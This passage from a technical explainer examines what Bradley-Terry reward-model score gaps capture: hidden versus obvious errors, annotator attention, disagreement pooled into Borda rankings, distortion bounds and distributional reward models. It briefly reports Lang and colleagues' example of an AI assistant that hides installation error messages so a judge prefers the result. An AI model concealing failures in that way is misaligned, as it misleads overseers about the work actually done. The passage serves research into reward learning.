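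Gradient clipping, a simpler and common technique that caps the size of each update, raised Gemma's reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0%, about half of NormBT's gain. Without the running average, the distances drifted as the network changed during training, and average accuracy fell to 67.8%, well below the ordinary loss's accuracy.

NormBT also increases the influence of pairs that are close because the two responses barely differ. Annotators' choices between near-duplicates are mostly noise, and the ordinary loss gives them little influence. Xie and colleagues had fewer of these pairs because they used curated data and removed pairs with identical ratings. They caution that noisier data may need additional handling.

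## Does a large score gap mean a strong preference or a near-certain one?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a reward model scores one response 4.6 points above another, an annotator has a 99% chance of preferring the higher-scored response. This probability is different from preference strength, which is how much better the annotator thinks the response is. Training fits only the probabilities, so a larger gap means a stronger preference only if strength and probability rise together.

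The usual assumption is that people choose less consistently when two options are closer in value. A 60% majority would then suggest a small difference and a 99% majority a large one. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the technical name for this assumption, Simple Scalability, which says that every option has a position on one scale of value and that the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their positions. A rival explanation for inconsistent choices is that some options are hard to compare. Two health insurance plans may differ in price, the doctors they include and the treatments they cover. A buyer could often pick the wrong plan even if the other were much better, and Si points out that such mistakes could be far worse than Simple Scalability implies.

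*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating a raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends testing a reward model on held-out comparisons and checking its calibration and its effects in use.

### A spelling mistake and a dosing mistake

Suppose judges compare two pairs of answers to medical questions. The answers in the first pair are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake, and 99% of judges prefer the other. In the second pair, one answer recommends a dangerous dose, but the mistake is hard to notice, and only 60% of judges prefer the safe answer. The log-odds are

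$$\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.6 \qquad\qquad \log\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.4$$

A reward model that fits these frequencies exactly gives the spelling correction a score gap eleven times as large as the dosing correction's. Both gaps correctly predict what judges will choose, but they put the corrections in the wrong order of importance, because a judge who understood both mistakes would care far more about the dose.

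The 60% could arise if one judge in five notices the dangerous dose and always picks the safe answer, while the others see no difference and pick at random. The judges who notice may feel very strongly, but each of their choices counts only once. A policy trained on these scores would get as much reward for correcting one spelling mistake as for correcting eleven dangerous doses.

In Whitfill and Slocum's version of this example, both mistakes are easy to see, so the two score gaps are about equal. A preference frequency can't go above 100%, so once a difference is obvious to everyone, making it more important hardly changes the frequency. If the medical mistake is hidden, its gap falls below the gap for the trivial mistake, even though the medical mistake matters more.

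In practice, a reward model might not reach a gap of 4.6 on the spelling pair, because pairs with very similar text have less effect on training. But this happens regardless of how much the difference matters, so it would also shrink the gap between a safe dose and a dangerous one that differs by a single digit.

### How inconsistent choices can reveal strength

We have good reason in theory to expect choice frequencies to carry information about how strong a preference is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied which reward functions would remain possible after a learner had seen unlimited data of a given kind. Their theorems cover sequences of actions, and a single response to a prompt is the simplest case.

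If annotators always choose the more valuable response, their choices reveal only the order of the responses. Three responses worth 0, 1 and 3 produce the same choices as three worth 0, 1 and 100. Collecting more of this ordinal information doesn't show how far apart the values are.

Now suppose that annotators make mistakes, and that the probability of choosing the first response is

$$P = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\text{value of first} - \text{value of second})\big)$$

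$\beta$ sets how consistent the annotators are. With $\beta = 1$ and three responses valued at 0, 1 and 3, annotators prefer the second to the first 73% of the time, the third to the second 88% of the time, and the third to the first 95% of the time. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* why these frequencies are enough to recover the differences in value. Each probability corresponds to exactly one input of the sigmoid, so a learner can work backwards from 73%, 88% and 95% to differences of 1, 2 and 3. This determines the values up to a constant added to all of them. Noisy choices therefore reveal how far apart the values are, while perfect choices reveal only their order.

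Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show how order alone can lead to a wrong decision. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and is the better choice, but if the win is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, noiseless comparisons rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last.

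In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) found a similar problem with three paths across a three-by-three grid. One path was good, one was bad and the third was slightly worse than the bad one. They ran a Bradley-Terry method 100 times with all three pairwise comparisons, which were consistent with each other. The results did not capture how much better the good path was than the other two. They improved when a person also specified that the difference between the good and bad paths was about twice the difference between the bad path and the worst one.

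Skalse and colleagues stress that their positive result depends on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. Unlimited data means annotators judge every pair many times, so the data show how often each response wins. Real datasets typically contain one comparison per pair, and a single win is compatible with a true win rate of 60% or 99%.

The form of the noise affects the answer even when the frequencies are exact. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, frequencies of 99% and 60% correspond to gaps of 2.33 and 0.25. The gap for the spelling correction is then nine times the gap for the dosing correction instead of eleven, and these two frequencies can't show which ratio is right. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) state in *Time Will Tell* that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices alone without assumptions about the noise, although response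 times can help.

### Why the noise has to be the same for every pair

The difference between nine and eleven matters much less than variation in $\beta$ from pair to pair. A reward model fits the log-odds of a choice, which equal $\beta$ times the difference in value. If $\beta$ is the same for every pair, a pair with twice the log-odds has twice the difference in value. If $\beta$ is ten times as large for one pair as for another, equal differences in value produce log-odds that differ by a factor of ten.

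He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a model of choice in which this happens:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = F\left(\frac{u(i)-u(j)}{d(i,j)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the value of an option, $d$ measures how different the two options are in kind, and $F$ is an increasing function such as the sigmoid. Options that differ in more ways are harder to compare, so a large $d$ brings the probability closer to 50%.

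They illustrate this with a 1969 experiment in which Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. The log-odds are 1.73 and 0.71, so the same difference in area produced log-odds more than twice as large in the easier comparison.

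Another of their examples, usually credited to the statistician L. J. Savage, is about a child who can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell. The child prefers it to the plain bicycle but still can't choose between it and the pony. In the Bradley-Terry model, the bicycle and the pony have equal scores and the bicycle with the bell scores far above the plain one, so the child should almost always choose it over the pony. The bell adds little value, but the two bicycles are easy to compare because nothing else differs. A spelling correction in an otherwise identical answer is the same kind of improvement.

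### Small differences and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, applies this idea to reward models. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*$$

The true difference, $\Delta^*$, is the difference in value that the annotator would see after considering all the relevant information. The attention multiplier, $\beta$, is zero or more and measures how much that difference affects the choice. The default tendency, $\eta$, covers influences such as the order of the responses, their format or an eye-catching feature. All three can vary from pair to pair.

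The formula comes from the theory of rational inattention, which assumes that people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. In the simplest version of the theory, $\beta$ is one divided by that effort, so the annotator's choice depends less on the true difference when checking takes more effort. Xing uses the formula as a simplified description of real annotators and does not claim to derive it for all of them.

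The table applies it to three pairs with no default tendency. The true differences are invented.

| Difference between the answers | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Share preferring the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious spelling mistake | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 99% |
| Dangerous dose that is hard to notice | 20 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Slightly clearer wording | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

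The wording pair is hard to judge because the two answers are close in value, while the dosing pair is hard because the difference is hidden. The Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs the same small score gap, although the difference in value is fifty times as large in the dosing pair. Xing argues that hidden differences are more dangerous for AI safety, since an answer can be fluent but misleading, and a plan can look helpful but create risks later.

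Low attention also makes each label less informative, so a few careful judgements can be more useful than many quick ones. Xing derives a lower limit on the number of labels needed to decide which of two responses is better. For an error rate of at most 5%, the limit is 20 labels when annotators prefer the better response 60% of the time, while a single label is enough when they prefer it 99% of the time. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number needed. If attention is zero and there is no default tendency, annotators split evenly and their labels contain no information about the true difference.

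A default tendency can lead most annotators to choose the worse answer. Suppose the answer with the dangerous dose has a more familiar format, which lowers the log-odds of choosing the safe answer by 1. The log-odds then fall from 0.4 to −0.6, and only 35% of annotators choose the safe answer.

Lang and colleagues examine a related problem in which judges can't see everything that matters. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages when an installation fails. A judge who sees no errors may assume the installation worked and prefer that result. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the judge always sees the same thing after the same events, the learned reward measures how good the assistant's work looks to the judge. With more comparisons, the reward measures this apparent quality more precisely.

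### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Unequal attention can reverse the order of two responses as well as distort the size of the gap between their scores. Xing constructs a case where this reversal happens even though the majority is right about every pair.

Three responses, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. There are no default tendencies, but attention varies. Annotators find B and C easy to compare, A and B harder, and A and C hardest. This could happen if B and C are nearly identical apart from one visible mistake in C, while A takes a different approach. The attention multipliers for these pairs are 2, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, so the log-odds are 2.0 for B over C and 0.4 for both A over B and A over C. If annotators judge each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

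| Pair | True difference | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

The reward model ranks B first, although A is the best response and most annotators prefer it to B. This happens because the fit matches each response's total number of wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 120 times and B about 128 times. B wins more often because its advantage over C is easy to see.

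The result also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. If annotators judge A against B twice as often as the other two pairs and choose as before, the scores become about 1.09 for A and 1.00 for B, and the ranking is correct. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general result that, when no scores can reproduce the true preference probabilities, training finds the closest probabilities that scores can produce, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In that case, both the sizes and the directions of the score gaps depend on how often each pair was compared as well as on the annotators' preferences.

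### Can comparison data reveal the problem?

Xing gives a test for whether any set of scores can reproduce the preference probabilities exactly. The test adds up the log-odds around a closed loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. Exact scores exist only if the sum is zero for every loop. For the win rates of 75%, 75% and 90% in the previous section, the sum is 1.10 + 1.10 − 2.20 = 0. In Xing's example it is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores fit exactly, even though the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

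Data can pass the test and still give misleading score gaps. Let A be a correct medical answer, B the same answer with the hidden dosing mistake, and C a copy of B with an added spelling mistake. Suppose the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 4.6 for B over C and 5.0 for A over C. These pass the test because 0.4 + 4.6 − 5.0 = 0, and scores of 5.0, 4.6 and 0 fit them perfectly. Yet the spelling mistake lowers the score by more than eleven times as much as the dangerous dosing mistake. A consistent preference for short answers or familiar formats can also pass the test, because the scores can include it.

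Pukdee and colleagues describe another way to get a perfect fit. Suppose developers draw every winner from one source, such as a strong language model, and every loser independently from another, such as a weak one. The Bradley-Terry model then holds exactly, and a response's score is the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the first source is to produce it as the second. A response that the strong model writes nine times as often as the weak one scores 2.2, whether it is much better than the alternatives or only more typical of the strong model's style.

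#### Why more data does not settle it

Xing also proves that the choice probabilities can't separate true differences, attention and default tendencies. For any true values and any attention multipliers, some set of default tendencies reproduces the probabilities exactly. The log-odds of 0.4 in the dosing pair have many possible explanations, including these:

- a true difference of 0.4 with attention of 1
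- a true difference of 20 with attention of 0.02
- a true difference of −1 with attention of 1 and a default tendency of 1.4, so that the answer most annotators prefer is the worse one

If annotators have no default tendencies, the majority must prefer the better response, which rules out the third explanation. The size of the difference is still unknown. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would not help, because all these explanations predict the same choices. Developers need other information, such as response times or experiments that record how annotators' choices change when they have more time or better tools.

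#### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for loops that don't sum to zero in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The dataset had 57,477 comparisons among 64 chatbots. Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of the total, and then pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots.

Xing found that even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Random variation alone produces some misfit, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which the Bradley-Terry model was exactly true. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in less than 1% of them. Scores therefore don't fit the real votes exactly, but the misfit is small. After a correction for random variation, it is about 0.0013 bits per comparison, where an evenly split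 choice carries one bit.

The evidence that attention causes the misfit is weak. The excess was largest for coding questions, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, which fits the idea that code takes more effort to check, but it was not statistically significant. Mathematics questions showed no excess, although their answers can also take a lot of effort to check. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the overall result was no longer significant at the 5% level.

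Differences between people could also explain the misfit. Si analysed two experiments, one on choices between snacks and one on judgements of how similar images are, and found that differences between participants explained similar failures well without any pair being especially hard to compare. The Arena votes combine many users and prompts, and each score belongs to a chatbot, not to a single response. The votes show that one score per chatbot is slightly too simple, but not how often annotators overlook serious mistakes. A mistake that nearly everyone overlooks might not affect the loop test at all.

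### Gaps between unfamiliar responses

A gap's size can also reflect a lack of relevant training data rather than preference strength or annotator agreement. Suppose two pairs of responses each have a gap of zero. The training data included thousands of comparisons similar to the first pair, and annotators split evenly on them. The second pair is in a language missing from the training data, and its scores happen to be equal. The sigmoid gives 50% for both pairs, but only the first 50% is based on evidence about what annotators choose.

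Statisticians call the unpredictability of the annotators' choices aleatoric uncertainty, and the uncertainty that more data would remove epistemic uncertainty. A single score gap can't represent both. If we add half an imaginary win to each side, as Glickman does, one win in one comparison and 75 wins in 100 both produce a gap of about 1.1, although the second is based on a hundred times as much data.

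A reward model can produce a large gap even when there was little relevant training data. The last layer returns a number for any text, and nothing in its calculation moves the gap towards zero when the text is unusual. A gap of 4.6 between two unfamiliar responses may come from a pattern that held in the training data but doesn't hold for them.

The theoretical guarantees have the same limit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, ideal training recovers the true probabilities for the kinds of pairs that appear in the data, but their proof doesn't cover other pairs. Skalse and colleagues note that when a learned reward function is used in situations very different from those in training, its values depend mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly argues that scores are comparable only between responses linked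 by similar training comparisons. If annotators compare code only with other code, the data give no basis for comparing the score gap between two programs with the gap between two poems.

This matters more when training a policy, because the policy's responses gradually move away from those that annotators compared. Developers can get some warning by training several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. If annotators are split on a familiar kind of pair, all the models should give gaps near zero. If the models lack relevant data, their gaps are more likely to disagree. However, models with the same design can make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that the data is good.

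### When a gap does measure strength

A score gap measures the strength of a preference if attention is the same for every pair and there are no default tendencies. Xing's formula then reduces to a constant times the true difference. Some set of scores will fit the choices exactly, and its gaps will be proportional to the true differences, though the unit is unknown.

An experiment on visual judgement comes close to this case. Tavares, Perona and Rangel asked 25 people to decide which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and recorded 31,854 choices. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference, which ranged from zero to three steps. When Xing analysed the data, the combined choices followed a sigmoid with a slope of 1.14 per step, so the log-odds of a correct choice were proportional to the true difference. That slope corresponds to correct choices about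 76% of the time for one step, 91% for two and 97% for three.

The bars differed in only one visible way, which kept the difficulty similar from pair to pair. Even so, the slopes for individual participants ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a difference of one step, the least sensitive participant would be correct about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. If different people judged different pairs, as annotators often do, the same true difference could produce score gaps that vary by a factor of six.

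A reward model can also estimate gaps that are too large to measure from direct comparisons. If annotators almost always prefer A to F, their choices show only that the gap is large. But suppose four responses of intermediate quality connect A to F, and annotators prefer each response to the next 75% of the time. Each of the five steps adds 1.10 to the score gap, for a total of about 5.5. A similar chain could in principle show that dangerous medical advice lowers the score more than a spelling mistake does, even when everyone notices both. This works only if the steps are about equally easy to judge and the dataset contains enough of them.

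Large differences between ordinary responses are often easy to see. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators stated a high amount for the better answer to a question about common data structures, where the rejected response was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". They stated a low amount when both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately and the preferred one was more formal and informative. For pairs like these, a stronger preference probably goes with a more predictable choice.

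A score gap is therefore a reasonable guide to how strong a preference is when the responses answer the same prompt, annotators can readily see how they differ, and the training data include many similar pairs. Two summaries of a short post may meet these conditions if the annotators have read the post. Two long medical answers may not, because annotators can easily check the spelling but need time and medical knowledge to check a dose.

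Whitfill and Slocum also tested directly whether a larger gap means a stronger preference, using more than 25,000 response pairs. They trained one model on the choices with a Bradley-Terry loss and another on the stated amounts, then compared each model's score gaps with the stated amounts for new pairs. The model trained on amounts had a mean squared error 56% lower. This suggests that the amounts contain information about strength that the Bradley-Terry gaps miss, but the 56% figure probably overstates how much. Bradley-Terry gaps are in log-odds, so part of their error may come from the difference in units, and a model could rank the differences correctly and still have a high error. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model because they don't follow a logistic distribution. That argument is weaker, because the model assumes a logistic distribution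 for the errors in judging a given pair, not for the true differences across a whole dataset.

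## What does the score mean when annotators disagree with each other?

A 70% preference for response A over response B could come from one judge who picks A seven times out of ten, or from a population in which 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on how often each response won, so the best-fitting score gap is 0.85 in both cases. Reward models normally receive the prompt and the response but not the annotator's identity, so training pools everyone's choices as if one person had made them.

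Asking each annotator the same question twice would tell the two cases apart. Wavering annotators would repeat their first answer only 58% of the time, while members of the split population would always repeat it. Real annotators show some of both patterns. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistent individual annotators were and found a continuous range, with no separate group of unreliable people.

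### Sixty people against forty

Suppose sixty people prefer A by 2 units of value and forty prefer B by 6. Each chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which one unit of value adds one unit to the log-odds. The average difference in value between A and B is

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 6 = -1.2$$

so B is better on average by 1.2 units. The share of choices that A wins is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-6) \approx 0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.002 \approx 0.53$$

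A reward model that fits this rate scores A above B by 0.12, but an annotator with the group's average values would pick A only 23% of the time.

The sigmoid levels off at large differences, so making a strong preference stronger barely changes the win rate. If the forty people preferred B by 60 units instead of 6, A's win rate would fall only from 52.9% to 52.8%. Pooling distorts the score gap less when preferences are weak compared with the noise. If everyone's original preferences were a tenth as strong, A would win 47% of the time and the score gap would be −0.11, close to the average difference of −0.12.

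More data would not solve the problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that when the function linking value to choice is curved, two populations can have identical choice rates but differ in average value, even for a single pair of responses. Averaging also assumes that a unit of value is the same size for everyone, which comparisons can't establish. Someone who thinks each person should count equally, however strongly they feel, could reasonably say that A should win.

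### Ranking by average win rate

When annotators disagree, a reward model trained on their pooled comparisons ranks more than two responses by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. A response's Borda count is the average rate at which it beats the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

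The result follows because the best fit matches predicted wins to actual wins, as in the earlier examples with three responses. For a response $y$ with score $r(y)$, this means

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

where $z$ runs over the responses that $y$ could meet. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

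Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Leaving it out spares the majority a small inconvenience but greatly harms the minority. Including the information therefore has the higher average value, even though leaving it out has the higher Borda count.

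If people always choose the response they value more, each person adds a response's percentile in their own ranking to its Borda count, so people with stronger preferences have no extra influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the scores rank responses by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. This condition fails when some people love a response and others hate it, but most are indifferent to the alternatives.

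The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose sixty people prefer A to B and B to C, while forty prefer B to C and C to A. C could be a copy of B with a spelling mistake. If the data include only A and B, A has the higher Borda count, because sixty of the hundred people prefer it. Adding C puts B ahead, because all hundred people prefer B to C, while only sixty prefer A to C.

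| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Without C, the reward model would rank A first. Adding C, an inferior copy of B, puts B first because B's wins over C raise its score. The best-fitting scores are then about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. Such copies are likely because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. The social-choice survey describes a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but developers still have to decide how to measure closeness.

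### How much value can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how far a policy trained on pooled comparisons can fall short of the best policy for the average user. They define a training method's distortion as the largest value, over all possible populations, of

$$\frac{\text{average value of the best available policy}}{\text{average value of the policy that the method produces}}$$

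A distortion of 2 means that users could, in the worst case, get half the value they might have had.

Their analysis covers one prompt and unlimited comparisons. Every user values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, with the same consistency $\beta$ for everyone. If a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6. When each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

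$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}} \approx 2.34$$

A population like the one in their proof shows why. Suppose 18.7% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With $\beta = 4.6$, the minority almost always picks A and the majority picks it 39% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish A from the other responses, even though its average value is 2.3 times that of any other.

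Gölz and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback, which achieves this limit. It uses no scores. Instead, it looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy it is allowed to choose. The bounds for $\beta = 4.6$ are as follows:

| Method | Policy free to change | Policy kept close to its starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
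| Nash learning | 2.34 | At most 2.34 |

When the policy is free to change, Nash learning therefore guarantees at least 43% of the best average value, while the usual method guarantees at least 18%. If developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the usual method's distortion has no upper limit.

Keeping the policy close to its starting model makes this problem worse because the reward model may have learned mostly from responses that the policy rarely writes. Suppose 96% of users value response C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 4% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Annotators prefer B to C in 4.9% of comparisons and A to C in 4.4%. If almost all comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A. Training a policy that can rarely write C then favors B over A, even though B's average value is 0.04 and A's is 0.19. Annotators who compared A and B directly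 would choose A 69% of the time.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how much value a typical reward model loses. Gölz and colleagues don't determine how large the usual method's distortion can be when the compared responses come from the policy's own starting model. Drawing the responses from that model would rule out the mismatch in this example.

### Do scores reflect real disagreement?

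Annotators often disagree in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that keep each annotator's answer. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed.

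They also read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an ambiguous prompt was a factor in about a fifth of each. Factual or other errors contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Most disagreements therefore seem to come from differences in taste or interpretation, although annotators can also disagree because only some of them notice an error.

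Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry reward models did not tend to give disputed pairs smaller score gaps than undisputed ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen undisputed one, where 0.5 is chance. Models trained on majority votes scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, while models trained on every annotator's vote scored 0.44 and 0.49. Training on every vote shrank the gaps on both disputed and undisputed pairs. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average predicted probability for the preferred response fell from 79% to 67%.

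#### A test on subjective prompts

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, December 2024) examined prompts with more than one good answer, such as a question about the best season of the year. Three annotators sorted 150 response pairs, 25 from each of six datasets, by type and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The researchers then compared the average estimates with the probabilities from a widely downloaded open reward model.

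The correlation was 0.80 for the 44 prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for the 106 with several. The average error was 16 percentage points for the single-answer prompts and 26 for the others. Whether the two responses were paraphrases made little difference to the correlation. The correlation was much lower on the two datasets that the reward model was not trained on (0.38) than on the others (0.73).

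As a remedy, they asked a language model, Llama 3 70B, to choose between the responses in each training pair ten times. If it chose one of them $k$ times, the pair's margin was

$$m = \frac{|k-5|}{5}$$

The margin $m$ is 1 for a 10–0 annotator vote, 0.6 for an 8–2 vote and 0 for a 5–5 vote. The loss subtracts this margin from the score gap $\Delta$, giving $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$. When the two scores are equal, the gradient pushing them apart is 0.73 for a pair with a margin of 1 and the usual 0.5 for a pair with a margin of 0.

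The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers and barely changed on the others. On the two unfamiliar datasets, it rose from 0.38 to 0.49. These gains are small for a test of this size and could be partly due to chance. The target was also three people's guesses about a population, not the population's votes. The remedy only reduces the influence of a contested pair relative to other pairs. The pair still has one recorded winner, and training still raises that winner's score.

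### Using every vote

Developers who have several votes on a pair often keep only the majority's choice. In the 60/40 example, this turns A's 53% into a unanimous win. If they do this for every pair, pooled training follows the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count, according to the social-choice survey. The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

The alternative is a soft label, the share $p$ of annotators who chose the first response:

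$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the first response's score minus the second's, and the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. The score gap then preserves the vote share, but a 2–2 split produces a gap of zero whether the annotators hold strong opposing views or don't care. Soft labels don't reliably improve the ranking either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels, then tested them on RewardBench. With MultiPref data, accuracy was 71.7% for soft labels and 75.9% for majority labels. With HelpSteer3 data, soft labels did better, at 79.4% against 77.7%.

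*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) treats disagreement as a sign that some annotators are less reliable, and gives their labels less influence. Its reliability estimates for MultiPref annotators averaged 0.65, and the lowest mostly belonged to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. This approach makes sense if annotators disagree because some miss errors, but if they differ in taste, weighting them by how well they agree with others would discount minority preferences.

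*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead trains several reward models that can disagree. The share of models that score A above B should match the share of annotators who prefer A, so a 60/40 split could become three models that favor A and two that favor B. On four datasets, two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that backs only one response in each pair. That baseline is weak, because a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60% preference for A. The main benefit is that each model can be used to train its own policy, which can then follow a coherent set of preferences.

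### Predicting a distribution of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that annotators prefer A to B is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function from the probit model. A second version divides the scale into fixed values and predicts a probability for each.

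They tested both on a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model wasn't told which instruction applied. With the mean-and-spread version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the training data contained only helpfulness labels and 77% when it contained only harmlessness labels. The figure fell to 53% with both kinds of label, because mixing the two standards increased the spread of each response's score.

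Taking the spread into account also made the model less likely to prefer harmful responses. The researchers collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response above the safe one in 25% of pairs. The version with fixed values did so in 32% of pairs using its mean score, but in only 13% using a score near the bottom of each response's predicted range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary reward model.

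#### What these models need from the data

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on one label per pair. Such data can show that choices are inconsistent, but the predicted spread mixes disagreement between people with inconsistency in each person's own choices. Several votes per pair help. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the mean and spread of scores, using all annotators' answers, including ties and whether each preference was slight or strong. Its AUROC for finding disputed pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and its accuracy was about the same as that of Bradley-Terry models. A model that predicted how annotators would distribute their ratings from 1 to 5 reached an AUROC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both models find disputed pairs better than chance but would still miss many.

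Comparisons also don't determine the unit of the spread, because doubling every mean and standard deviation doesn't change any predicted choice. Fang and colleagues prove that two quality thresholds resolve this. For example, the thresholds might be 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of judgements put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

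With MultiPref data, an ordinary mean-and-spread model reached 73% accuracy on RewardBench, and adding these labels raised that to between 78% and 82%. But the labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so part of the improvement may come from what those models had learned about response quality, and the fitted spread may not match how much people disagree.

A normal distribution, defined by its mean and spread, also can't represent two opposing groups of annotators, because it has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that repeated human ratings often form separate clusters. Its model can predict several peaks, and did so more often for responses that divided annotators. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that models trained to predict the full distribution of ratings often tracked disagreement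 better than those trained to predict only its variance. But the predictions bunched in the middle, understating the difference between items that people agreed on and items that divided them.

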